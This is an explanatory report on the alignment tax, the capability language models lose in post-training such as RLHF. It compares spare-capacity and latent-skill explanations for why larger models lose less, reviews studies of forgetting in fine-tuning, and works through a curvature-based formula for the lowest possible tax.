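# Why larger language models may lose less from alignment training: spare capacity or skills already present

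## What is the alignment tax, and what are the two explanations of its size?

The alignment tax is the capability a language model loses when its developers train it to behave as people want, such as by following instructions and declining harmful requests. For example, training that makes a model a better assistant may also make it worse at translation. In early studies, large models lost less than small ones, and there are two main explanations. The first is that a large model may have spare capacity, so it can learn new behaviour with little disruption to what it already does. The second is that a large model may already be able to act like an assistant before this training, so the training changes little.

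### From base model to assistant

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers that set how strongly its units act on one another. The units are arranged in layers. Width is the number of units in each layer, and depth is the number of layers. Developers usually increase both together. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, studied a family of models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters in which the width was always 128 times the number of layers. Comparing small and large models in such a family cannot show the effect of width alone.

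Training starts with pretraining, in which the network processes a large body of text (400 billion tokens for each model in that family). After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. The resulting base model continues text, which isn't always useful. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

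Post-training is all the later training that shapes behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues, then at OpenAI, began with the base model GPT-3 and hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers. They trained the model to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked competing answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

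The contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the trained models did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including two of reading comprehension and one of French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They greatly reduced it by mixing updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, a form of replay.

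To measure how far post-training has moved a model, researchers often use the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For a new distribution *p* and an old one *q* it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log [p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token *x*. Suppose a base model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Had training changed nothing, it would be zero. In practice one averages over many positions in many texts.

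KL divergence from the starting model is a useful measure because it seems to track both the reward gained in training and the damage to earlier skills. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of this divergence for much of the training. *RL's Razor* (2025) followed individual training steps on a small image task and found that the steps with larger KL shifts tended to be the ones that increased error on an older task.

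### Capability lost at a fixed level of alignment

People also use "alignment tax" more broadly. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, applies it to any additional burden of making an AI system aligned. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* splits that burden into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. The comparison of large and small models concerns only lost performance, which can be negative when post-training improves a score. The essay measures this loss by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If an aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to get back to its old score, it needs twice the computation, a tax of 100%.

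Researchers usually calculate the loss by subtraction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for instance, subtracts a model's score on a general test suite after safety training from its score before. The flaw in this formula is that it doesn't account for how well aligned the model has become. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a model of 3 billion parameters. Its translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling as its reward rose, while its common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. The same model can therefore show a gain, a small tax or a large one, depending on the test and on when its developers stop training.

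The alignment tax is therefore better defined as the capability a model loses in reaching a stated level of aligned behaviour. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, uses essentially this definition, with the tax "measured at a fixed safety level".

An invented example shows how much the level matters. Take 100 test requests, count how many a model handles as a good assistant should, and measure capability with an exam marked out of 100. A small and a large model go through the same post-training. The small one ends up handling 80 requests well and has lost 6 exam points; the large one handles 60 well and has lost 2. It looks as if size cuts the tax by two thirds. Now suppose the researchers also test the small model at earlier points in its training, and train the large one for longer:

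| Requests handled well | Exam points lost, small model | Exam points lost, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 2 |
| 70 | 4 | 4 |
| 80 | 6 | 6 |

Size makes no difference here. The large model seemed to lose less from alignment training because its training had stopped at a lower level of alignment. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the large model had finished at 90 requests, its loss at that point would have hidden any advantage it had at 80.

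Giving every model the same training data does not solve this, because a larger model then gets less data per parameter. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports forgetting as high as 3.1 nats of extra prediction error in a model with 160 million parameters, but only about 0.1 in a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family. It concludes that the largest models show little forgetting "because they are underfed, not because they are large". The forgetting appeared when they were trained on more tokens.

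Models that finish at the same level of alignment can still start at different levels. Askell and colleagues found that larger models did somewhat better on their tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness before any alignment work, so a large model may have less to improve. A fair measure of the tax should include that head start, because it is part of the explanation that larger models already have the skills.

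Forgetting is a fall in performance on earlier tasks caused by training on new ones. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) traces the study of its severe form, "catastrophic forgetting", back to around 1990. Lin and colleagues treat the alignment tax as forgetting, which makes sense when post-training changes the weights, but forgetting can't fully explain the tax for every kind of alignment. Askell and colleagues also tried aligning models with only a long prompt of 14 sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. A prompt changes no weights, so it cannot overwrite anything. Yet with the prompt, the smaller models wrote worse code, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote somewhat better code. The researchers guess that the prompt confuses small models. If so, some of a small model's tax may be confusion rather than lost ability, at least on tests like these.

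### The spare-capacity explanation

Spare capacity is a model's room to learn something new without disturbing what it already does. Many different settings of a network's weights perform equally well on a given task. The more weights there are beyond what the task needs, the more such settings exist, and the more likely it is that one of them also handles a second task and lies close to the present weights. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) makes this point about neural networks in general. Applied to alignment, the argument is that a larger model has more weights than its pretraining text requires, so post-training can find a nearby setting that produces assistant behaviour and keeps the old abilities. There is then less interference, meaning damage to one ability from a weight change made for another, and the tax is smaller. A small model with no spare capacity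 has no such setting nearby, so some ability has to be lost. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and Qiu, 2026) makes the strong claim that a model pretrained close to saturation cannot absorb new information without overwriting some of the old.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, provide partial evidence for the proposed mechanism. They trained small image networks of various widths on one set of data and then on another, and checked which units were most active on each. Narrow networks mostly reused the units already used for the early data, whereas wide ones relied more on others. But the narrow networks' problem was difficulty learning the *later* data, which is related to forgetting but distinct from it. The result therefore supports the idea of limited room without showing that room protects old abilities.

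### The latent-skill explanation

A latent skill is something that a base model can do but does not do by default. Pretraining text includes many patient, good answers to questions, and a model that predicts this text accurately must be able to produce such answers. According to the latent-skill explanation, a larger model has learned to do this better than a smaller one, so post-training only has to make helpful answers the default. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching. It requires a smaller shift in the model's output probabilities and, presumably, smaller changes to its weights, so it damages fewer other abilities. The idea owes most to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which proposes the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users.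 *LIMA* reports training a base model of 65 billion parameters on 1,000 chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons.

This result does not yet explain why size matters. The hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues makes no claim about size, and their result does not show that a small base model has less assistant behaviour already present. That is an additional assumption, which needs its own evidence. The hypothesis itself is also less settled than the result suggests. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that successes with a few examples show only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that the hypothesis does not define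 "knowledge" and "capabilities" precisely, and that its supporters have used different measures: the number of examples needed, the number of parameters changed, or whether a good prompt is enough.

### Both may be at work

The two explanations are compatible. Latent skill affects how much a model's behaviour has to change, while spare capacity affects how much damage a given change does, and a large model could easily have both advantages. Bai and colleagues mention both when they explain why alignment training did their large models so little harm. They say that larger models learn from fewer examples in fine-tuning and do not forget much. Their experiments were not designed to separate the two explanations. They also asked whether RLHF teaches new skills or "simply" concentrates a model on part of what it could already produce, and called the question subtle and perhaps ill-defined.

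The two explanations may be connected. Spare capacity during pretraining plausibly helps a model learn to imitate a good assistant alongside everything else in the text. If so, spare capacity helps produce the latent skills that alignment training later draws on. It therefore makes sense to ask how much each contributes to the smaller tax, and under what conditions.

### What depends on the answer

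The alignment tax matters partly for commercial reasons. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can move to a rival whose model is less aligned and more capable. Anyone who wants small models to be well aligned therefore has a reason to find out why they lose more performance than large ones.

If spare capacity explains the size of the tax, the tax should be largest for small models pretrained on a lot of data. The number of pretraining tokens per parameter is a rough measure of how full a model is. Askell and colleagues pretrained all their models on the same 400 billion tokens, or about 31,000 per parameter for the smallest model and about 8 for the largest. The small models were also by far the fullest, so comparing models in that family doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect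 of fullness. On this view, a developer could lower a small model's tax by pretraining it on less text, though the model would know less, and large models would start to lose their advantage as developers pretrained them on more.

If latent skill matters more than spare capacity, pretraining on text with more and better examples of assistant behaviour could keep the alignment tax low even in a small model with no capacity to spare.

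Some remedies would work under either explanation, so their success is little evidence for one over the other. Harwani and Zheng pretrained billion-parameter models first on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and then mostly on English. Replacing 30% of the training updates with batches of the English text improved the models' final English in every case. They interpret this as early exposure reserving capacity for later training, but it could equally be that the models learned the skill early.

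Which explanation is right also affects what researchers can learn from small models, which are much cheaper to experiment on. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. If small models lose more because they lack spare capacity, a small model pretrained on little text might be a fair stand-in for a large one. If they lose more because they lack latent skills, that model would be a worse stand-in than a small model pretrained on more text, since it would have read even fewer examples of what an assistant does.

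## Does the alignment tax really shrink as models grow?

The claim that the alignment tax is smaller for large models comes largely from a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues gave seven models of different sizes the same kind of alignment training. The small models got worse at general tests, but the two largest did not. Many of the later studies that people cite for or against the claim instead measured how much a model forgets when researchers fine-tune it on a new subject or task. Small models forgot more in one of these studies, large models forgot more in another, and a third found no consistent relation with size.

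### The experiment of 2022

The seven models had the same design as those of Askell and colleagues. They ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. Online workers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues used these choices to train reward models for RLHF, which they called "preference models".

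The recipe did little to protect old abilities. Unlike Ouyang and colleagues' recipe, it had no replay. It penalized KL divergence from the starting model, but the researchers gave the penalty so little weight that they thought it might be unnecessary.

The measure of capability was average accuracy over seven public tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Each test had a zero-shot form, in which the model gets only the question, and a few-shot form, in which it first gets some solved examples. After alignment training, the small models scored lower on the zero-shot tests, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher. On the few-shot tests, those two models scored about the same as before.

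The few-shot result suggests that the training taught the large models little that these tests measure. A base model given an exam question without solved examples may not recognize that it is supposed to answer it. Solved examples and training as an assistant both make the task clear. If the training had added knowledge, the few-shot scores should have risen too. The models therefore probably got better at following instructions, and the tax on the two largest was close to zero.

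The question format may also have exaggerated the small models' losses. The multiple-choice questions listed the possible answers, and Bai and colleagues found that this helps large models and hurts small ones. They warn that it can make scores seem to jump at a certain model size. Similarly, Askell and colleagues had made small models worse at coding just by adding a long prompt.

The same pattern appeared in programming. The researchers took models already fine-tuned on Python code, gave them the usual alignment training, which contained almost no code, and asked them to complete short functions. The small models got worse and the large ones got better. The gain was modest. The largest code model did slightly better when given a suitable prompt instead of alignment training. The 3-billion-parameter model is missing from this comparison because its training was unstable.

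Bai and colleagues took their suggestion that large models resist forgetting from earlier work by Ramasesh and colleagues and did not test it. Based on their caveats, a model with 13 million parameters may instead have lost accuracy partly because it was learning from unreliable scores. Nearly all the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. A much smaller model's replies look quite different, so the preference models were scoring text unlike their training data. The small models were also harder to train stably, and the researchers cut some runs short.

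Unequal levels of alignment, however, probably don't explain the result. Training raised the workers' ratings by roughly the same amount at every size, so the large models, which were rated higher before training, were also rated higher after it. The small models would have needed more training to reach the same level, and that would probably have reduced their performance further. Comparing models at the same level of alignment would then show a larger advantage for the large ones.

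A side experiment with the preference models also found a milder trade-off in a larger model. These models had to learn to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. This drop isn't forgetting, since the models learned both goals at once.

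### Forgetting when a model learns a new subject

Alignment training mostly changes how a model answers. Fine-tuning on a new subject, such as law or chemistry, may also require it to learn new content. A model could already be able to act as an assistant and still have learned little about case law. A finding that model size affects forgetting during subject fine-tuning is therefore evidence about forgetting in general, but only indirect evidence about the alignment tax.

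The best evidence that small models forget more comes from this kind of fine-tuning. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned them on twelve kinds of text, including scientific papers, company e-mails and legal documents, in amounts from 300,000 to 30 million tokens. They took each model at the point where it predicted unseen text of the new kind best, and measured forgetting as the rise in its prediction error on pretraining text. Across 1,500 runs, this formula fitted the results well:

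rise in error = A · D^β / [(1 + B·p) · N]^α + E

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of fine-tuning tokens, and *p* the share of pretraining text mixed in as replay. The researchers fitted the other five numbers separately for each kind of text. Because *N* is in the denominator, a larger model forgets less. For scientific papers α is 0.74, so doubling *N* cuts the first term by about 40%. With 30 million tokens and no replay, the published values give a rise of about 0.7 nats for the smallest model and 0.1 for the largest.

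Replay shrinks this difference. For scientific papers *B* is 544, so in the formula 1% replay has the same effect as giving every model 6.4 times as many parameters. The rises are then about 0.2 and 0.07 nats. A study that uses replay should therefore find a weaker effect of size than one that doesn't.

Small models in this work lost up to 80% of what they gained in pretraining, a finding people often cite. The figure comes only from the scientific papers, and it seems to measure training effort rather than ability, since Bethune and colleagues go on to express the loss in hours of computing. Because prediction error falls more and more slowly during pretraining, a fairly small rise can cancel most of the training, so the figure does not mean that the models lost 80% of their skills.

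The study addresses two objections to earlier comparisons. *A Deafening Silence* suggested that large models forget little because they have read too little text for their size. Bethune and colleagues aimed to train every model on 100 tokens per parameter. The actual figures ranged from about 124 for the smallest model to 79 for the largest, a small difference for models that vary thirtyfold in size. The other objection is that larger models get less fine-tuning data per parameter when every model sees the same text. But α is greater than β for all twelve kinds of text, so the formula predicts less forgetting in larger models even if the fine-tuning data grow in proportion to model size. With ten times the parameters and ten times the fine-tuning data from scientific papers, the first term would fall to about 36% of its original value.

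Among larger models, the trend can reverse. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, took four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, an open family of models that had already gone through post-training. They trained each on five small writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or composing a headline, with 1,000 examples per task. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones. Before and after, they tested the models on six general benchmarks:

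| Parameters | Average score before | Points lost | Share of score lost | Points lost with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 9.3 | 19% | 1.8 |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 14.4 | 25% | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 17.1 | 26% | 1.0 |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 20.9 | 31% | 2.0 |

After the plain version of this training, the largest model scored slightly lower than the smallest model had scored before the training. The largest model had not learned much more than the others, since the gain on the new tasks was between 2.1 and 2.9 points at every size. Riemer and colleagues note that this contradicts the finding by Ramasesh and colleagues that the 2022 explanation relied on. They suggest that larger models forget less when the new dataset is large, as in continued pretraining, but may forget more in ordinary fine-tuning.

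These losses are a poor measure of an alignment tax because the models were already aligned when the experiment began. One of the six benchmarks measures instruction following, so part of the loss may have been in assistant behaviour.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) also started from aligned models in *CapTrack*. They fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on mixtures of general and legal or medical data. They then compared scores on 28 benchmarks covering knowledge and reasoning as well as habits such as answer length. Overall, forgetting had no consistent relation with model size.

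The effect of model size varied by skill. Smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly, and most of the losses in mathematics and in covering the relevant points of an answer occurred in small and medium models. Thede and colleagues found no clear trend for code, reasoning or languages other than English.

They also tested whether the specialised data caused the forgetting, by training the medium-sized models on a general collection of instructions and preferences instead. This did not consistently reduce forgetting, so the difference between alignment training and subject fine-tuning may affect how much a model forgets less than one would expect. But the test used only medium-sized models, so it can't show whether model size has the same effect in both kinds of training.

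### Why the studies disagree

The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, may explain much of the disagreement. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools, with many combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per step). The gentler of two combinations scored only 1.03 points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more on the tests of earlier abilities. On a chemistry task, choosing the settings by the new task's score alone raised that score by 2.2 points but lowered the score on earlier abilities by a further 7.1 points.

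Joshi and colleagues repeated the analysis on a 14-billion-parameter model, and the main findings held. The larger model could still forget catastrophically, and suitable settings could still prevent most of the damage. They conclude that limited capacity alone does not explain catastrophic forgetting. Their experiment doesn't show which of the two sizes forgets less, but it implies that comparing sizes is unreliable if the training settings suit some models better than others.

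Both conflicting trends are open to this criticism. Developers usually lower the learning rate as models grow, but Riemer and colleagues chose their settings in trials on the 3-billion-parameter model and used them for all four sizes, so the training may have been too aggressive for the 14-billion-parameter model. When they added a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model, forgetting nearly vanished at every size and no longer rose steadily with size, though the models also learned a little less. With a penalty ten times weaker, the larger models again forgot more.

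Bethune and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their two largest models had a learning rate less than a third of that of the other three, which could have made them look more robust. Some evidence suggests that this was not the main cause of their apparent robustness. A formula fitted only to the three smaller models, which shared one learning rate, predicted the error of the two larger ones to within 0.83% on average. But with a total error of around 3 nats, that would be a discrepancy of about 0.025 nats, or about a quarter of the largest model's forgetting.

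The studies also cover different model sizes. The largest model Bethune and colleagues tested is smaller than the smallest one Riemer and colleagues tested. Forgetting may well fall steeply up to about a billion parameters, with other factors mattering more after that. Thede and colleagues could hardly have detected a weak trend among larger models with only seven models from three families. Their largest Qwen model also has a different design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Model family mattered a good deal in their results. After training on legal data, scores for knowledge and skills fell by 11.3% in Gemma models and 4.3% in Llama models, while Qwen models stayed stable.

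How much a model loses also depends on the training method. In the same study, models that learned by imitating sample answers lost 12.7% on average, while those that learned from pairs of better and worse answers lost less than 3%. *RL's Razor* similarly found that a 3-billion-parameter model forgot less with reinforcement learning than with imitation when both methods taught it the new skill equally well. The 2022 experiment used reinforcement learning and the scaling-law work used ordinary next-token training, so there is no reason to expect their losses to be the same size.

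Another problem is that a weak model has less to lose on a benchmark. Guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options, so a model that starts at 30% can hardly fall, however much it forgets. Dividing the loss by the starting score, as in the table above, does not fully correct for this. If guessing earns an average of 20 points across those six benchmarks, the four models lost 33%, 38%, 37% and 43% of their score above that level. The largest model still lost the most, but the difference is less striking. In the 2022 experiment, this problem would have made the small models' losses look smaller, so it can't explain why they appeared to lose more.

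The choice of tests could also have made the tax on large models look too small. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the damage appeared when a model had to write something, such as code or a solution to a math problem, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. Multiple-choice tests made up much of the average that Bai and colleagues reported. The largest model passed their programming test, which did require writing, but that test covers only one skill. The average also leaves out translation and reading comprehension, where Ouyang and colleagues had found a tax. Thede and colleagues studied an 80-billion-parameter model that kept its scores for knowledge and instruction following after legal training but lost 16.4% on multilingual tests.

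Tokens per parameter could still explain the original result, because the two models that showed no alignment tax were also trained on the fewest tokens for their size. Later evidence of a size effect among models with roughly equal tokens per parameter makes it less likely that this is the whole explanation, but that evidence comes from much smaller models and a different kind of training.

### How firm the effect is

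It is fairly well established that very small models forget more than models with around a billion parameters, at least when they learn a new kind of text. Very small models probably also have a higher alignment tax than models with more than ten billion parameters, though this is less certain. Bai and colleagues observed this difference directly, and accounting for how aligned the models were would, if anything, make it larger, which answers the most obvious objection, that the large models were simply less aligned. But the observation comes from one family of models, and almost all the feedback was collected from the largest.

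The evidence that the tax keeps shrinking between about 7 and 70 billion parameters is much weaker. In these studies, the training method and learning rate can affect forgetting in that range more than model size does. A good test would compare base and post-trained versions of models of several sizes at the same level of alignment, with a learning rate suited to each size. Until that test is done, the main finding to explain is that very small models lose general ability in alignment training that barely harms much larger ones.

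## Why can the size of the tax not tell the explanations apart?

The size of the alignment tax cannot separate the two explanations because both predict a small tax in large models. A large model might lose little because changes to its weights do little damage, or because it needs only a small change to behave like an assistant. A short calculation makes this exact and shows that measuring the size of the weight change as well can help tell the explanations apart. The calculation is a simplification made for this report and has not been published, though researchers have used its components before.

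### The lowest possible tax

Suppose post-training changes a model's weights by *D*, a list with one entry per weight. The tax is the resulting rise in the old-task loss, meaning the model's error on what it learned before, such as predicting pretraining text. If pretraining left that error at a minimum, the model sits at the bottom of a valley, and a small step raises the error by about

tax = ½ · D′HD

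*H* is the curvature of the loss, or how steeply the valley rises. With a single weight, *H* is an ordinary number and the tax is ½ · *H* · *D*², so moving twice as far makes the tax four times as large. With many weights, *H* is a square table of numbers that gives the steepness in every direction. *D*′ is the list *D* written as a row, so that the product is a single number. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) used this approximation to explain forgetting in image networks.

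Now let *b* be the improvement in behaviour that post-training has to achieve, and let *g* list how much the behaviour improves per unit of change in each weight. For a small update, the requirement is

g′D = b

The sum of each weight's change times its effect on the behaviour must equal *b*. The behaviour responds more to changes in the weights when the entries of *g* are larger.

Many updates meet this requirement. Minimizing the tax among them gives *D* = *k* · *H*⁻¹*g*, where *k* is a number and *H*⁻¹ is the inverse of *H*, which is large in directions where the curvature is small. The cheapest update therefore favours directions that affect the behaviour strongly and the old skills weakly. Choosing *k* so that the behaviour improves by exactly *b* gives

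lowest tax = b² / (2 · g′H⁻¹g)

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) combines the same two approximations, a curve for what is lost and a straight line for what is gained, to analyze fine-tuning in language models. Comparing model sizes is difficult because the tax is one number, while *b*, *g* and *H* are all unknown and may all change with size.

### Three ways to reach the same low tax

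Take a small model in which only one weight matters, with *H* = 4 and *g* = 1, and suppose its behaviour must improve by *b* = 1. The weight has to move by 1, and the tax is ½ · 4 · 1² = 2. Three different advantages would each give a larger model a quarter of that tax:

| Model | Curvature *H* | Responsiveness *g* | Weight change | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lower curvature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
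| More responsive behaviour | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Less overlap with old skills | 4 in one direction, 1 in another | 0 in the first, 1 in the second | 1 | 0.5 |

Lower curvature is a form of spare capacity. The larger model's weights move just as far, but the movement damages its old skills less. Mirzadeh and colleagues found signs of this effect when they trained networks on one set of scrambled handwritten digits and then another. With training settings that favour low curvature in both stages, their measure of forgetting was 1.6. It rose to 12.5 when they dropped those settings from the first stage only, and to 4.8 from the second only. The settings also affect how far the weights move, so lower curvature may not be the only reason for the reduced forgetting. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) reports a similar association in safety training, where the SaferDialogues dataset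 led to lower curvature and less forgetting than other safety tasks.

The latent-skill explanation predicts that the behaviour will be more responsive to weight changes in the larger model. In the example, each unit of weight change improves the behaviour twice as much, so the weight moves half as far and does a quarter of the damage. Starting closer to the target behaviour has the same effect. If the larger model needs an improvement of only 0.5, then with *H* = 4 and *g* = 1 the weight also moves by 0.5 and the tax is 0.5.

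The last row concerns overlap, or how far the new behaviour depends on the same directions as the old skills. Suppose a model can move in two directions, one with curvature 4 and the other with curvature 1. The tax is 2 if the behaviour depends only on the first direction and 0.5 if it depends only on the second, although the model's curvature is the same in both cases. A direction that the old skills hardly use is also a form of spare capacity, but a model could have learned to keep assistant behaviour separate because its pretraining text contained many examples of it, which would be closer to latent skill.

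Overlap matters because how much a model forgets depends on what it learns next as well as on how robust it is. In *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021), networks that had all learned the same first task, and so started from the same curvature, forgot very different amounts depending on the second task.

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of how overlap might change with size. It treats safety and each capability as directions in a model's internal representation, the list of numbers a layer uses to encode its input. For a single capability, the tax rate is the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and the safety direction. The rate is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they coincide.

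Young then divides overlap into two kinds. Incidental overlap arises only because a model has to fit many unrelated features into limited space. If the directions are random, its expected contribution is the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the width, so 100 capabilities would add 0.1 at a width of 1,000 and 0.01 at a width of 10,000. Intrinsic overlap comes from the tasks themselves and does not shrink as width grows. Young expects arithmetic and translation to have mostly incidental overlap with safety, and persuasive writing and chemistry to have intrinsic overlap. The account of incidental overlap is a version of the spare-capacity explanation, but this overlap shrinks only if the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the width. Young presents no experiments, and real models don't arrange their features at random.

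### What the weight change adds

In the table, the required weight change halves only when the behaviour is more responsive, and stays at 1 when curvature is lower or there is less overlap. Measuring how far the weights moved can therefore help distinguish greater responsiveness from the other explanations, which the size of the tax cannot do.

This holds beyond the one-weight example. The improvement *b* can never exceed the length of *g* times the length of *D*, so the weights must move by at least *b* divided by the length of *g*. Curvature doesn't appear in that limit, so spare capacity cannot lower it. Spare capacity can even make the lowest-tax update longer. Suppose a behaviour responds equally to two directions, with *g* = (1, 1). If both have curvature 4, the lowest-tax update is (0.5, 0.5), with a length of 0.71 and a tax of 1. If the curvature of the second direction falls to 1,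 the lowest-tax update becomes (0.2, 0.8). The tax drops to 0.4, but the length rises to 0.82 because the update moves further in the direction that does less harm.

The rows for lower curvature and for a more responsive behaviour could describe the same model with its weights measured in different units. If we halve the number that represents each weight and have the network double it before use, the model works exactly as before, but its curvature goes from 1 to 4 and its responsiveness from 1 to 2. A raw weight change therefore means little when comparing two models. Dividing it by the length of the original weights removes this problem, although the typical size of a weight may depend on width.

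### Training rarely finds the cheapest update

The formula gives the lowest possible tax, and a real model's tax is usually higher. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that improves the new behaviour fastest, regardless of the damage. In the example with curvatures of 4 and 1 and *g* = (1, 1), that means moving by (0.5, 0.5), for a tax of 0.625 instead of 0.4. A training run that used only the first direction would move by (1, 0), for a tax of 2. That is five times the lowest possible tax for the same model and the same behaviour, a bigger difference than any in the table.

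Liu and colleagues measured how the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, affects forgetting. They pretrained small GPT-2 models with two optimisers, AdamW and Muon, then fine-tuned each model separately with each optimiser on mathematics, code and instruction following. Among models that had learned the new task equally well, those fine-tuned with their pretraining optimiser had forgotten less. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which its developers had pretrained with AdamW, fine-tuning with AdamW on mathematics again gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting.

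Liu and colleagues also show that the choice of learning rate can reverse a conclusion. An earlier study had found that fine-tuning with LoRA causes less forgetting than fine-tuning all the weights. Liu and colleagues reproduced this result when they used only the learning rate at which each method learned best. When they compared many learning rates, they could always find a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much as a given LoRA model and forgotten less. A comparison of model sizes that uses only one learning rate per size could be misleading for the same reason.

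*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives one possible reason for the learning rate's influence. It describes training models to stop using some of the rules they had learned. The models' behaviour depended on the number of steps times the learning rate, but the information inside them seems to have decayed with the number of steps times the *square* of the learning rate. If so, cutting the rate to a tenth and training for ten times as many steps would change the behaviour just as much but do only a tenth of the damage to that information.

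A low learning rate can also make a model look robust because it has learned less. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that a small fixed rate severely reduced performance on the new task. Marek and colleagues avoided this problem by training every model to the same error on Spanish text. Lower fine-tuning rates still reduced forgetting of English, with diminishing returns. A high learning rate in *pretraining* also reduced forgetting, probably because it leads to lower curvature. These models all had 6 million parameters and the same error on English before fine-tuning, so low curvature isn't always a sign of a larger model or one with more spare capacity.

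The training objective also affects the size of the tax. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) describes a simulation that compares two objectives with the same target gain on a new task. The one resembling imitation severely disturbed the old behaviour, while the one resembling reinforcement learning left it largely intact. *RL's Razor* argues that, among the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to find those with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, whereas imitation can end up far from it.

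Even so, a method that takes little account of curvature is not always at a disadvantage. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (Shu, Mu and Dai, 2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with a method that estimates the gradient by making small random changes to the weights, with both updates given the same average squared length. In its analysis, the random method does less damage when the curvature along the gradient is above average, and more when it is below average. Neither method measures curvature, so which one does less damage depends on the model and the task.

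These effects can also alter the weight change. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, trained the same 1-billion-parameter model with two recipes and found that, for a given size of weight change, one recipe changed the outputs five to six times as much as the other. If developers choose better training settings for large models than for small ones, both the tax and the weight change could shrink as models get larger, for reasons unrelated to capacity or latent skill.

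### Where the approximations fail

The formula assumes small updates, and Mirzadeh and colleagues warn that it can be arbitrarily inaccurate for larger ones. Shiromani tested a similar formula for KL divergence on six published weight updates. Its predictions were accurate to within about 6% for the four smaller updates, but the actual divergence for the two largest was 1.2 to 2.1 times the prediction. One of these two had moved the weights by 12% of their length. In the same study, imitation training of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, moved its weights by about 15%, so the formula may be unreliable for that kind of post-training.

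The gradient can also change direction during a long run. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that an update can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and still bend towards them. A direction that looks unused at the start of training may therefore not stay harmless.

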